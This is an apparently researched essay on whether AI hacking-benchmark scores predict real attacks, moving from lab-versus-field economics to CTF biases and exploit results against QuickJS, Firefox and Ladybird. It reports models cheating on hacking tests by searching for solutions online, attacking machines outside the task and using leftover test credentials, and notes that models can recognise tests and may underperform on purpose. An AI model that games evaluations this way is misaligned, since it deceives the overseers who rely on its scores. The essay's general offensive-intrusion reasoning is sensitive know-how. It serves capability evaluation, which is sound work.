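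The main example is an earlier experiment by List with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, buyers offered a price and dealers chose what quality to supply. Dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, even though the rules didn't require it. This happened both in an abstract version of the game and with real cards that a professional later graded. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, dealers gave little extra quality for a higher price unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back. The same kind of people were selling the same goods, so the change of setting is the most likely explanation for the difference.

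The economist Colin Camerer replied that most laboratory experiments are not meant to generalise to a particular setting, that experimenters can change most of the features Levitt and List object to, and that laboratory results have matched field results well anyway. *Generalizing from Lab Experiments (2024)*, a critical term paper from Humboldt University in Berlin, gives Camerer's tallies of how often the two agreed. Laboratory and field results clearly disagreed in one of six closely matched comparisons. Among the looser matches, more than 20 agreed and two differed sharply.

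Camerer also reanalysed the card data and found no statistically reliable difference between the laboratory and the show floor in how strongly non-local dealers responded to price. The term paper reports a simple regression on the same data that found an effect of setting, significant at the 1% level. One student regression shouldn't carry much weight, but the two results needn't conflict, because Camerer tested whether quality rose with price at a different rate in the two settings, while the regression tested whether the overall level of quality differed.

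The tallies have the same ambiguity. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) noted that Camerer used different standards of agreement for different studies. He counted one pair of lab and field results as agreeing because the effects had the same sign, another because the coefficients were similar, and another because people's generosity in the two settings was modestly correlated. A lab effect could have the same sign as the field effect but a very different size.

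Coppock and Green applied one standard to 12 studies that had run parallel experiments in the laboratory and the field. They found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of effects, which suggests that laboratory results predict the order of field effects fairly well. A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the effects are similar in size. Coppock and Green warn that the figure may be distorted, because researchers choose which comparisons to make and which to publish.

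### What has to be true for each to hold

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) argue in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that critics and defenders of laboratory experiments hardly disagree about whether the direction of an effect generalises to the field. Levitt and List, who are among the critics, think it probably does, even where the size of the effect doesn't. Kessler and Vesterlund argue that most experimenters claim no more than this, since few of them expect a revenue difference between two laboratory auctions to be the same dollar amount in a government auction.

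They use a general formula to show why size is so much harder to transfer:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

The size of an effect carries over from the laboratory to the field only if the influence of the cause under study doesn't depend on the other causes, and each extra unit of that cause adds the same amount to the outcome. The direction of the effect carries over as long as more of the cause never pushes the outcome the other way and no change in the other causes reverses the effect.

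Suppose the chance that a hacking attack succeeds equals the model's skill multiplied by the share of intrusions that defenders miss. On a practice network without defenders, that share is 1, so improving the model's skill from 0.4 to 0.8 raises its success rate by 40 percentage points. On a network whose defenders miss one intrusion in ten, the same improvement still raises the success rate, but by only 4 points.

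The test's ranking of models holds in the field only if the models are alike in everything else. Suppose model A succeeds in 80% of its attempts on the practice network and model B in 60%, but A is noisier, so defenders miss only 10% of its intrusions, compared with 30% of B's. Against defenders, A then succeeds 8% of the time and B 18%. More skill still helps both models, but ranking them by test score would identify the wrong one as more dangerous.

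Kessler and Vesterlund argue that laboratory studies should correctly predict the direction of an effect in the field. In Mitchell's psychology data, about one in seven effects went in the opposite direction in the field.

### Why effects shrink

Some of the gap between laboratory and field results appears when experiments are repeated in the laboratory. List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, describes a large effort to repeat published psychology experiments. Fewer than 40% of the repeats gave a significant result, and the effects were about half as large as the originals. In a similar exercise in economics, about two-thirds of the results replicated, again with smaller effects.

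One reason is publication bias. Suppose a reminder letter really raises the share of people who pay a bill on time by 1.4 percentage points, and a small trial measures this with a standard error of 3 points. A measured gain will be statistically significant only if it is about 5.9 points or more. If journals print only significant results, every positive estimate they print will be at least four times the true effect, even if all the researchers are honest.

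DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, studied nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice. They compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 trials that two large American "nudge units" had run, covering 23 million people. The academic nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and those of the nudge units by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves. The nudge units' average effect was therefore in the same direction but about a sixth of the size, mostly because the academic figure was inflated, not because the nudges had moved from research to practice.

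Publication bias is less of a problem for capability scores, because developers usually run the same benchmarks on one model after another. Selective reporting may instead affect field results. A company has more reason to announce that its model found a flaw in a famous browser than to list the programs in which the model searched and found nothing. Published successes on real software probably make models look more reliable than they are, unless the testers also report how many targets they tried.

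The choice of test sites can make results misleading even when every trial is sound and every result is public. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households, of an American programme that mailed households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the other 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. The early sites weren't typical, because utilities in more environmentalist areas tended to adopt the programme sooner and their customers responded more. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, which had more to save.

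Allcott's predictions drew on ten large experiments and adjusted for measured differences between households, much as the transport formula adjusts for kinds of target, but the problem remained. Testers who want to try a model on real systems face the same problem, because they can only use systems whose owners agree. An organisation that invites a simulated attack may have unusually good security, or it may have just realised that its security is bad.

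List, who has spent much of a career promoting field experiments, doesn't think economists should abandon the laboratory. List argues that different experimental designs measure different quantities, and that economists are wrong to treat them as rival estimates of one number. On this view, many apparent failures to replicate show that an effect changes with the setting. List cites work by Holzmeister and colleagues, who drew on 86 studies of how results vary. They found that differences in experimental design and analysis mattered more than differences in the people studied, and that accounting for all three roughly doubled the usual margins of error.

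If a model completes 80% of attacks on an undefended range and 8% on a defended one, neither score is a mistake. But the margin of error a tester reports for the 80% usually covers only random variation between repeated runs, not the variation that would come from a different team building the range or choosing the model's tools.

### How far does "it can happen" go?

The psychologist Douglas Mook published a well-known defence of artificial experiments in 1983. He argued that critics often attack experimenters for failing at something they never attempted. An experimenter may want to know whether something can happen at all, rather than how often it does, or may be testing a theory's prediction about the laboratory itself. An experiment may also show how strong an effect is by producing it under conditions that ought to prevent it.

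Part of this defence carries over well to capability tests. One verified case of a model writing a working exploit for a current browser without human ideas shows that models can do this, however unusual the test was and however often the model failed. Mook's point about unfavourable conditions applies too. A model that succeeds with a small budget and poor tools would presumably also succeed with the larger budget and better tools of a well-funded attacker.

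However, this defence of simplified tests applies only to the conditions they included. Completing an attack on an undefended network does not show whether the model could do the same with a security team watching.

Mook's argument also applies only when a model succeeds. A model that fails in the laboratory may still succeed elsewhere, yet a developer who releases a model without extra safeguards is usually relying on a failure. A threshold such as "31% of virology questions" depends on estimating a quantity, which Mook said an experimenter need not do. A developer who defends a test as a demonstration of what is possible can't then use its score to forecast how much damage a release would do.

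Mook accepted that research findings ultimately matter because they help people understand everyday life. Mitchell adds that how closely laboratory and field results must agree depends on the decision. A researcher choosing what to study next may be satisfied with a small correlation, while a government agency about to pay for a programme may find even a large one insufficient. AI developers and regulators, like the agency, may need more than a large correlation between test results and real-world performance.

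### Tests that rank people and models

The experiments described so far mostly measured the effect of some cause, whereas a capability test scores a model. Employers have long scored people in a similar way. They test applicants, hire some of them, and later check how well they work. This is a simple way to measure a test's predictive validity, meaning how well its scores predict later performance.

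In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined how well the main hiring methods predict job performance. Employers see the later performance only of people they hired, who differ less from one another than the full pool of applicants. This weakens the measured correlations, so researchers had been adjusting them upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that these adjustments were often too large. They estimate a correlation of 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability, where the standard figure had been 0.51. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42.

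Even the best method thus accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance (0.42² is about 0.18). It is still useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because applicants who score higher perform better on average. But it is weak evidence about any one applicant, and a developer deciding whether to release a model has only that model to judge.

Work-sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job, had a correlation of 0.33 with job performance. They resemble the job more than an interview does but apparently predict performance no better. Similarly, a realistic practice network doesn't guarantee that test results will predict what an AI can do on a real one.

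Tests probably rank AI models more reliably than they rank job applicants. Applicants for one job tend to be fairly similar, and supervisors' ratings are a noisy measure of how well they work, while models released two years apart can differ enormously. The image-recognition programs of the 2010s are a direct example. Researchers had compared these programs on the same few sets of test images for about a decade, and may have tuned them to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built fresh tests for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version of ImageNet, the best-known set, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new version of CIFAR-10, another set.

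When Recht and colleagues carefully tried to recreate the ImageNet test with new images, every program's score fell by more than ten points. The ranking stayed largely the same, and programs that had gained on the old test gained even more on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning to the old test had not caused the drop. The size of the drop is striking because the new test was no closer to field conditions than the old one.

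Rankings may not hold up as well for current language models. Most of the programs that Recht and colleagues compared were trained on the same standard set of images. Developers of language models each collect their own data, so one model's training data may include the solutions to a set of puzzles while a competitor's doesn't. This contamination raises only some models' scores, so it can change their ranking.

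### Where the comparison with AI tests breaks down

Levitt and List's worries arise mostly because people behave differently when someone is watching. The software being attacked in a hacking test does not, so these worries matter less for such tests unless the tests include people who respond to the intrusion. They matter more for trials where novices follow a model's advice in a laboratory. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

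Most of the numbers from psychology and economics measure a difference between two conditions, such as aggression with and without violent media, whereas a puzzle score measures a single level of performance. Differences tend to carry over to the field better than levels do, because anything that shifts both conditions equally cancels out. In the card experiment, Camerer's comparison of how dealers responded to price showed no reliable gap between lab and field, but the comparison of overall levels did show one. Uplift trials also measure a difference, so the evidence from other sciences applies better to them than to a score on ExploitGym.

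The average outcome may also be the wrong thing to predict for attacks. Governments want to know a nudge's average effect because a tax office, for example, sends its letter to everyone. An attacker can try a thousand companies and profit from the three where the attack works. If a model's success rate falls from 80% in a test to 1% in the field, a policy analyst would call that a failure to generalise, but a criminal with a long list of targets might still find 1% good enough.

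Psychologists can also assume that the people in next year's field study will resemble those in last year's experiment, but AI testers cannot assume the same of models. By the time testers have compared a model's scores with its performance in the field, its developer may have released a successor that is better than any model in the comparison, and the testers will have to extrapolate from the weaker models.

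Testers also can't correct capability scores with a rule taken from another science, such as "expect a sixth of the effect". The nudge studies started from estimates that selective publication had inflated, whereas a capability score can be too low if testers failed to elicit the model's full ability.

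## What do simplified targets leave out, and which way does each omission bias the result?

Testers can usually work out whether each difference between a simplified target and a real one makes a score too high or too low, but they have no general correction to apply. The direction depends on what they want to forecast. Suppose they want to forecast how often a capable attacker using the model would break into an ordinary company. The score is too high if the test made the job easier than it would be in reality, and too low if the test limited what the model could do.

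| Feature of the test | Score as a forecast | Where the bias shrinks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw certainly exists | Too high | Attackers who scan widely for vulnerable systems |
| A program confirms success | Too high | Tasks where an attacker can also see that the attack worked |
| Nobody defends the target | Too high | Companies that don't watch their networks |
| Noisy actions cost nothing | Too high | Attackers who don't mind losing a victim |
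| The answers may be in the training data | Too high | Attacks that use old, published flaws |
| The budget is small | Too low | Attackers with little money |
| The tools are weak | Too low | Attackers who use the model as sold |
| No human operator helps | Too low | Models acting alone |
| The puzzles are harder than an attacker's easiest route | Too low | Targets with no easy way in |

The third column matters because the size of a bias depends on the attacker, and for some attackers there may be none. For example, a criminal who scans the whole internet for one old flaw meets few of the obstacles that the first five features remove.

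### A flaw that is certain to exist

The format of a capture-the-flag puzzle reveals that a flaw exists. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to this "presumption of guilt" because the model doesn't have to find out which machines are vulnerable.

Their benchmark removes the presumption in stages. The 17 simplest challenges each have one machine with one documented flaw, and between 30% and 86% of human practitioners had solved them. A second group puts an undisclosed number of vulnerable machines on a network, often among fully updated ones. In a third, the model must break into one machine to reach the next. In the last group, an up-to-date web application firewall filters out suspicious requests before they reach the flawed program.

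Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models tested, solved 7 of the 17 simplest challenges at least once in five attempts. It scored 26% on the mixed networks and 27% on the chained ones, and no model got past a firewall.

The drop is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it, because the mixed networks are also bigger. Several models could exploit one particular flaw on a single machine, but none could on a larger network. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to harmless machines, though by their own definitions that challenge belongs to a set in which every machine is vulnerable. The larger number of machines may have been enough to make the models fail.

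Liu and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a general threat. That conclusion was reasonable for models from 2025 but is out of date. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, both models broke through a practice network that had no deliberately planted route.

Presuming that every target has a usable flaw distorts a forecast more when failed attempts cost the attacker more. Suppose a model breaks into 80% of the flawed web shops in a test, and one real shop in ten has a flaw it could use. Its success rate against randomly chosen shops would be 8%. That difference is severe for a forecast about one named shop, but a criminal with a long list of targets would just need ten times as many attempts per break-in.

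### Confirmation and remembered answers

A flag tells the solver at once that the attack has worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of confirmation helps on tasks other than hacking. They let models submit repeated answers and, in half the runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without. On a software engineering benchmark the gains were 16 and 13 points, and on three other benchmarks feedback made no statistically reliable difference. The study's hacking tests always gave feedback, so its effect on hacking remains unknown.

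The bias is probably small for exploit writing, because a real attacker can see whether an exploit gives control of a program. It is probably larger for vaguer goals. For example, a model that has copied ten thousand documents for a spy has no answer key to show whether the important ones are among them.

Models can also pass automatic checks by taking shortcuts. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking machines outside the task. The institute's staff read the transcripts to keep such successes out of its published scores, but other testers may not. Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, reports on tests by researcher Tarun Koyalwar in which models attacked 54 web applications. Some got in through exposed credentials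 or leftovers of the test setup, and conventional scoring counted these as successful exploits. Exposed credentials let attackers into real companies too, but finding a password that a tester left behind is weak evidence that the model could find one elsewhere.

Solutions in the training data also raise scores. A freshly generated flag, like ExploitGym's, prevents a model from reciting a memorised flag, but the model can still remember the method. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of AI agents for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), concludes that measuring progress will require targets whose answers no model has already seen.

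### Work that can be searched offline

The absence of defenders inflates some scores heavily and others hardly at all. A distinction that the security researcher Sean Heelan drew in January 2026, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, explains why. After having AI agents write exploits for a small JavaScript interpreter, Heelan argued that attackers can achieve more by using more computing power if the agent can search for solutions without human help and has a fast, accurate way to check whether they work.

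Exploit writing meets both conditions, and the attacker can do it offline. The attacker installs a copy of the program on a private machine, lets the agent fail there as often as necessary, and uses only the finished exploit against the victim.

In much of an intrusion, though, the agent has to do some of its searching inside the victim's network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the attempt. Heelan's examples are getting in, moving from machine to machine, keeping access and taking data out. He thought the interpreter experiments provided less information about these tasks, and suggested watching for progress in a similar job, keeping a company's live systems running, where some mistakes, such as deleting the main database, are also final. In January, he knew of no company that had fully automated that work. If companies begin to sell agents that can do it with general-purpose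 models, the same models are more likely to be able to operate inside someone else's network.

The absence of defenders matters little in a test of exploit writing such as ExploitGym, because a real attacker would also prepare the exploit with nobody watching. It matters much more on a practice network. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that its networks do not penalize actions that would trigger security alerts, so the agent can search inside the network as freely as if it were working offline.

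Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an AI attacker on the same practice networks with and without an AI defender. On two of the networks, the most effective defence cut the share of flags captured from 100% to zero. On a company-style network, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. When a smaller model acted as the defender, it locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Most of the researchers work for security companies. The two drops to zero also come from the best defence they tried, so a typical drop may be smaller.

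Attackers can also give themselves away when no one is hunting for them. *StealthBench* (2026) found that agents from several model families could solve some tasks only by taking reckless actions of the kind that ordinary monitoring can catch.

Offline and online work overlap. An attacker who knows what equipment a victim uses can build a partial copy of the network and rehearse on it. A criminal with a long list of victims can treat each network as one try in a larger search, but a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry can't.

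### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

Letting a model make mistakes without consequences can be enough to decide a test's result. The AI Security Institute's simulated corporate attack has 32 steps. If a model gets one try at each step and completes each with probability p, it finishes the attack with probability p³². That is 19% if p is 95%, and 3% if p is 90%.

If a model with a 90% chance of passing each step gets three tries per step, with no penalty for failing, its chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises to 0.999³², or 97%.

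Real defenders make some of those tries expensive. Let d be the chance that a failed try ends the whole attack because someone notices it. With up to three tries, the chance of passing a step is

s = p(1 + r + r²), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

Here r is the chance that a try fails without anyone noticing, so the three terms cover success on the first, second and third try. The chance of finishing is s³². For a model with p = 90%, the results are:

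| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 25% | 41% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 3% |

The model is equally skilled in every row. A test without penalties corresponds to the first row, while a company with a competent security team would fall somewhere further down. Even these figures overstate the attacker's chances, because they assume that only failed steps risk detection. If every successful step also had a 2% chance of exposing the intruder, the 97% would fall to 51%.

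Testers also can't tell a careful model from a sloppy one by its score on an undefended network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of the institute's test in 3 of 10 attempts. A model that gets one try at each step and succeeds 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attacks, as would a model that gets up to three tries at each step and succeeds on 67% of them. If the first mistake ended the attack, the careful model would still finish 30% of the time, but the sloppy one would finish about twice in a million attempts. Testers could tell the two apart by counting failed tries in the logs.

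These calculations assume that every step and every try is independent. They aren't, and this biases the results in opposite directions. Repeated tries at one step tend to fail together, as repeated attempts at a whole task do, so 97% is too high. But a model that succeeds on one step is also more likely to succeed on others. Suppose a model passes 99% of steps on half of all networks and 81% on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but with one try per step it would finish 36% of its attacks, not 3%, and almost all of the successes would be on the first half. The calculations are therefore a poor forecast for any particular model, but they do show that how mistakes are treated can matter more than a large difference in skill.

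### What holds scores down

Testers limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a low limit can stop a model before it reaches a solution. The AI Security Institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task in one measure of progress over time. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that this cap and the simple software around the model "artificially" lower success rates. The institute accepts this bias because, without the cap, recent models succeed too often to calculate a trend.

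Larger budgets don't fully solve the problem. McFadyen and colleagues gave ten models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten models' success rates were still rising at the limit, though a gain of only 0.3 percentage points from the last doubling of the budget would have counted as rising. But across the study's benchmarks, newer models generally got further with a large budget. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the newest models' abilities most and make progress look slower than it is.

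Many attackers could afford more than a tight cap allows. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's quickest run through the institute's hardest practice network cost an estimated $50.

Better software around a model also improves its performance. Liu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on PACEbench with their own agent software and with an existing alternative, and it scored about 65% higher with theirs. They had designed their software for challenges like these, so the comparison may overstate its advantage.

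*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger change. In an earlier study, people given 2025 chatbots and eight hours almost never solved the harder hacking challenges, even when they had technical backgrounds. In 2026, Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. The agent also used newer models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the models. Either way, the limit found in the chatbot study no longer held within a year.

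Automated tests usually leave the model to work alone, so one early failure in a long attack prevents testers from measuring the skills needed later. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) proposes giving agents the correct findings from the first stage so that testers can measure the second stage separately. Mythos Preview, for example, failed on a practice network for industrial systems because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the AI Security Institute could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

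A human partner could repair some of these failures in a minute. Koyalwar saw models identify the right machine and then repeatedly attack the wrong one. *Big Enough to Break Out* examined failed runs in which the model didn't use evidence in the transcript that pointed to a way forward. If a model passes each of 31 steps 95% of the time but can never do the remaining one of the 32, it finishes no attacks alone but about 20% of them with a person who can do that step.

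Puzzles can also demand skills that an attacker rarely needs. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten capture-the-flag challenges, one of which required recovering a message hidden in invisible text characters. The best model completed only 35% of the checkpoints. The models did best on common kinds of challenge and worst on those that required them to discover something in a nonstandard way.

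Each of those challenges also had a single route to the solution, whereas a company may have many weak points, including its employees' passwords. If a model had a 10% chance on each of ten independent routes, at least one would work 65% of the time. The figure would be lower for a defended company, because early failures might alert someone before the model had tried every route. For a target with no easy route, such as an up-to-date browser, a challenge may well be easier than the real task.

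### Which biases matter for which conclusion

A model's ability to recognise a test can also bias its score in either direction. The model may deliberately underperform, which would lower the score, or exploit its knowledge that the task is a test, which would raise it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all twelve models examined could distinguish records of tests from records of real use well above chance.

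The other biases have more predictable directions, but testers can't assume that they cancel, because they affect different kinds of work. In exploit writing, missing defenders barely affect the score, but tight budgets and weak tools still lower it, so a low score may well understate what an attacker could achieve against similar software. In a long intrusion into a watched network, the lack of consequences for mistakes probably raises the score more than the other biases lower it, at least for a model that makes many mistakes.

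Failure on an easy test can rule out a danger, so a tester with that aim can leave most of the upward biases in place, as long as the model gets a large budget, good tools and a person to help when it gets stuck. A tester who wants to show that a danger is real has to remove the upward biases, starting with the planted flaws and the lack of consequences for mistakes.

Heelan asked AI developers to test their models against real, difficult software such as the Linux kernel or Firefox, using billions of tokens, and to publish the number of tokens used and the number of working exploits. Heelan would find the result informative even if there were no exploits, provided that the number of tokens was very large.

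## What does success against a small interpreter say about a browser?

Heelan's call for tests on Firefox followed from an experiment on QuickJS, a much smaller program. Within eight months, AI companies had run tests of roughly that kind. The case is unusual because Heelan published a forecast along with the QuickJS result, and that forecast can be checked against later results on real browsers.

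### Forty exploits from one flaw

QuickJS is an interpreter for JavaScript, the language web pages use to run code. In January 2026 Heelan built agents on two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and gave both the same zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, which another Opus 4.5 agent had found. The agents had to write working exploits for this flaw in six scenarios, which differed in which protections were switched on and what the exploit had to do, such as write a file. A program then ran each exploit to check whether it worked.

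The two models produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. Most solutions took less than an hour. Heelan gave each model ten runs per scenario and capped most runs at 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours to solve the hardest scenario, at a cost of about $50. Heelan ran four agents on it in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150.

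These results are not precise enough to rank the models. Heelan says in the *Anamnesis* technical notes (copy hosted by GitHub user vinnip777) that ten runs are too few for that. Of the two scenarios Opus 4.5 didn't solve, it failed one and never attempted the other, because Heelan ran the hardest scenario only on GPT-5.2 to save money. In three scenarios, Heelan also stopped a model's runs once one of its agents had succeeded, so those scenarios don't yield a success rate.

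A bigger limitation is that all the exploits start from one flaw, which Heelan describes as powerful for an attacker. Forty exploits are good evidence that the models could attack QuickJS in many ways once they had that flaw, but much weaker evidence about what the models could do with a different flaw, even in QuickJS.

The agents got past the protections by using known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than by discovering new ways to defeat them. The hardest scenario included a sandbox, but it was unlike a browser's. It stopped the exploit from starting other programs but still let it write a file, which was the goal, so GPT-5.2 didn't have to break out of the sandbox.

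Heelan warned that QuickJS has an order of magnitude less code than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least an order of magnitude less complex. Heelan still expected models to be able to exploit the larger engines "either now or in the near future", though nobody could be sure without paying for the attempt. Heelan also predicted that a group's ability to write exploits and break into networks would soon depend on how many tokens it could use rather than how many hackers it employed.

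### The same model, a larger engine

The first results on Firefox came seven weeks later. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 search the browser for flaws, as they describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. They chose Firefox because it is complex and among the best-tested open-source projects. The model first rediscovered many old Firefox flaws, but it might have seen those in training, so the researchers moved on to the current version. In two weeks, the model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

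The researchers then asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws it had found. They ran it several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and it succeeded in two cases. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine running by itself. The researchers had removed the browser sandbox and some other defences, so neither exploit would have worked against the browser people use.

In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues report that they also tested five other Anthropic models, and all five failed. One of them was Opus 4.5, which had solved most of the QuickJS scenarios, so its success on the small interpreter didn't carry over to a large one. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether such success carries over.

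The two tests also differed in their starting material and budgets. Heelan supplied one flaw that was known to be useful, while the Firefox models had dozens of crashes to choose from, and many crashes are no use to an attacker. Opus 4.6 had about 350 attempts for $4,000, or around $11 each, compared with up to $30 for a run on QuickJS. A larger budget might have produced more than two successes, although some runs may have ended early because the model gave up.

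### 181 successes and two bugs

Ben Asher and colleagues thought it unlikely that models would remain so much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reran the Firefox exploit test with Anthropic's next model, which produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more runs.

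According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the testers sorted the crashes into 50 categories and ran the model five times from each, for a total of 250 trials. The model succeeded in 72% of them. But it was free to switch to a different crash, and nearly every successful run used the same two bugs.

Anthropic therefore ran a second version without those two bugs. hugobowne, in *Firefox 147*, gives the percentages from the system card's charts:

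| Model | Full exploit, all bugs | Full exploit, two bugs removed | At least partial control, two bugs removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

Mythos Preview still made some progress in most runs, far more often than the older models, but it lost the ability to finish. The weaker Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better without the two bugs. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet could recognise these bugs as the best candidates but couldn't use them, so it wasted effort on them.

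The 250 trials are good evidence about one narrow question, which is how reliably Mythos Preview can exploit this engine when those two bugs are present. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 67% to 78%. They are poor evidence about other bugs, because trials that rely on the same bug tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that such a sample is worth:

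n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of trials, m is the number that share a bug, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of trials on the same bug. If the 250 trials divide evenly between two bugs, m is 125. With a correlation of 1, the trials give only as much information as two independent observations. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about 19. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs for full exploits, so a tester who wants to generalise to the next Firefox flaw has close to four independent observations.

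Whether 72% or 4% is the better figure depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker with many unpatched flaws to choose from needs only one useful flaw, and Mythos Preview was very good at picking it out. But maintainers tend to fix the most dangerous flaws first, and in this test, fixing two bugs would have removed most of the model's full exploits.

The best scores on the original version are now close to the maximum. Anthropic reports full exploits in 131 of 250 trials for Opus 5, 221 for Mythos 5 and 245 (98%) for Mythos 5.1. But the test still leaves out the browser sandbox, and a model could in principle score 98% using only two bugs.

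### What the missing layers do

Developers of modern browsers assume that some of their code has flaws, so they run each website's code in a process confined by a sandbox. An attacker who takes over the JavaScript engine controls only that process and can't yet read the user's files. To go further, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the sandbox, and perhaps a third, in the operating system. Other protections inside the engine make it harder to take over in the first place.

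Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that even a flaw with one of its two highest severity ratings is usually not enough on its own to compromise Firefox. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity. Mozilla rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, generally without building an exploit to check. That is a sensible policy for a defender, but it means nobody can tell from the ratings how many of the 180 bugs would lead to working attacks.

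Several of the bugs could help an attacker escape the sandbox. To look for these, Mozilla let the model start as though it had already taken over the confined process. This simplifies the target in a different way, since the model doesn't have to break the first layer of defense before testers can examine the second. Mozilla's engineers also saw the model repeatedly try to escape by a route that had worked for human researchers. Those attempts failed because an earlier change to Firefox's design had closed that route.

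A comparison with a young browser gives some idea of how much the layers matter. Ladybird's developers are writing it without code from any other browser. The security firm Calif had Claude attack it in April 2026, months before the first alpha release, which Willison (2026) wrote about in November. *RCE in Ladybird* (Dang and Duong, 2026) reports that Claude found a flaw and wrote a working exploit within a few hours.

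Dang and Duong argue that any one of three separate layers of defense in Safari would stop the same attack, and that Chrome has equivalents. They estimate that a specialist team would need months to take over even the confined part of Chrome, and they attribute the difference to "eighteen years of security engineering".

They inferred this without testing it, and a model attacking Safari would presumably design a different attack. They also later learned that another researcher had found the same Ladybird bug a few days earlier and published an exploit. The developers' fix was incomplete, and Claude used a variant that the fix did not cover. The recent code change may have drawn Claude's attention to the weak spot.

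Dang and Duong also offer a reason why skill on one engine should carry over to another. JavaScript engines all implement the same language and are under pressure to run it fast, so their designers arrive at similar structures. A model that has learned from published attacks on Chrome's and Safari's engines has therefore already learned a good deal that applies to a new one. If that's right, QuickJS was a well-chosen small target, because attacking it draws on much of the knowledge that attacking a browser engine does, although QuickJS lacks the parts of a browser that surround the engine.

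### Browsers with their defences on

The April post that reported the 181 engine exploits also described attacks on complete browsers. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major web browser, with all defences enabled. In several browsers, it found the flaws and built the first stage of the attack without help.

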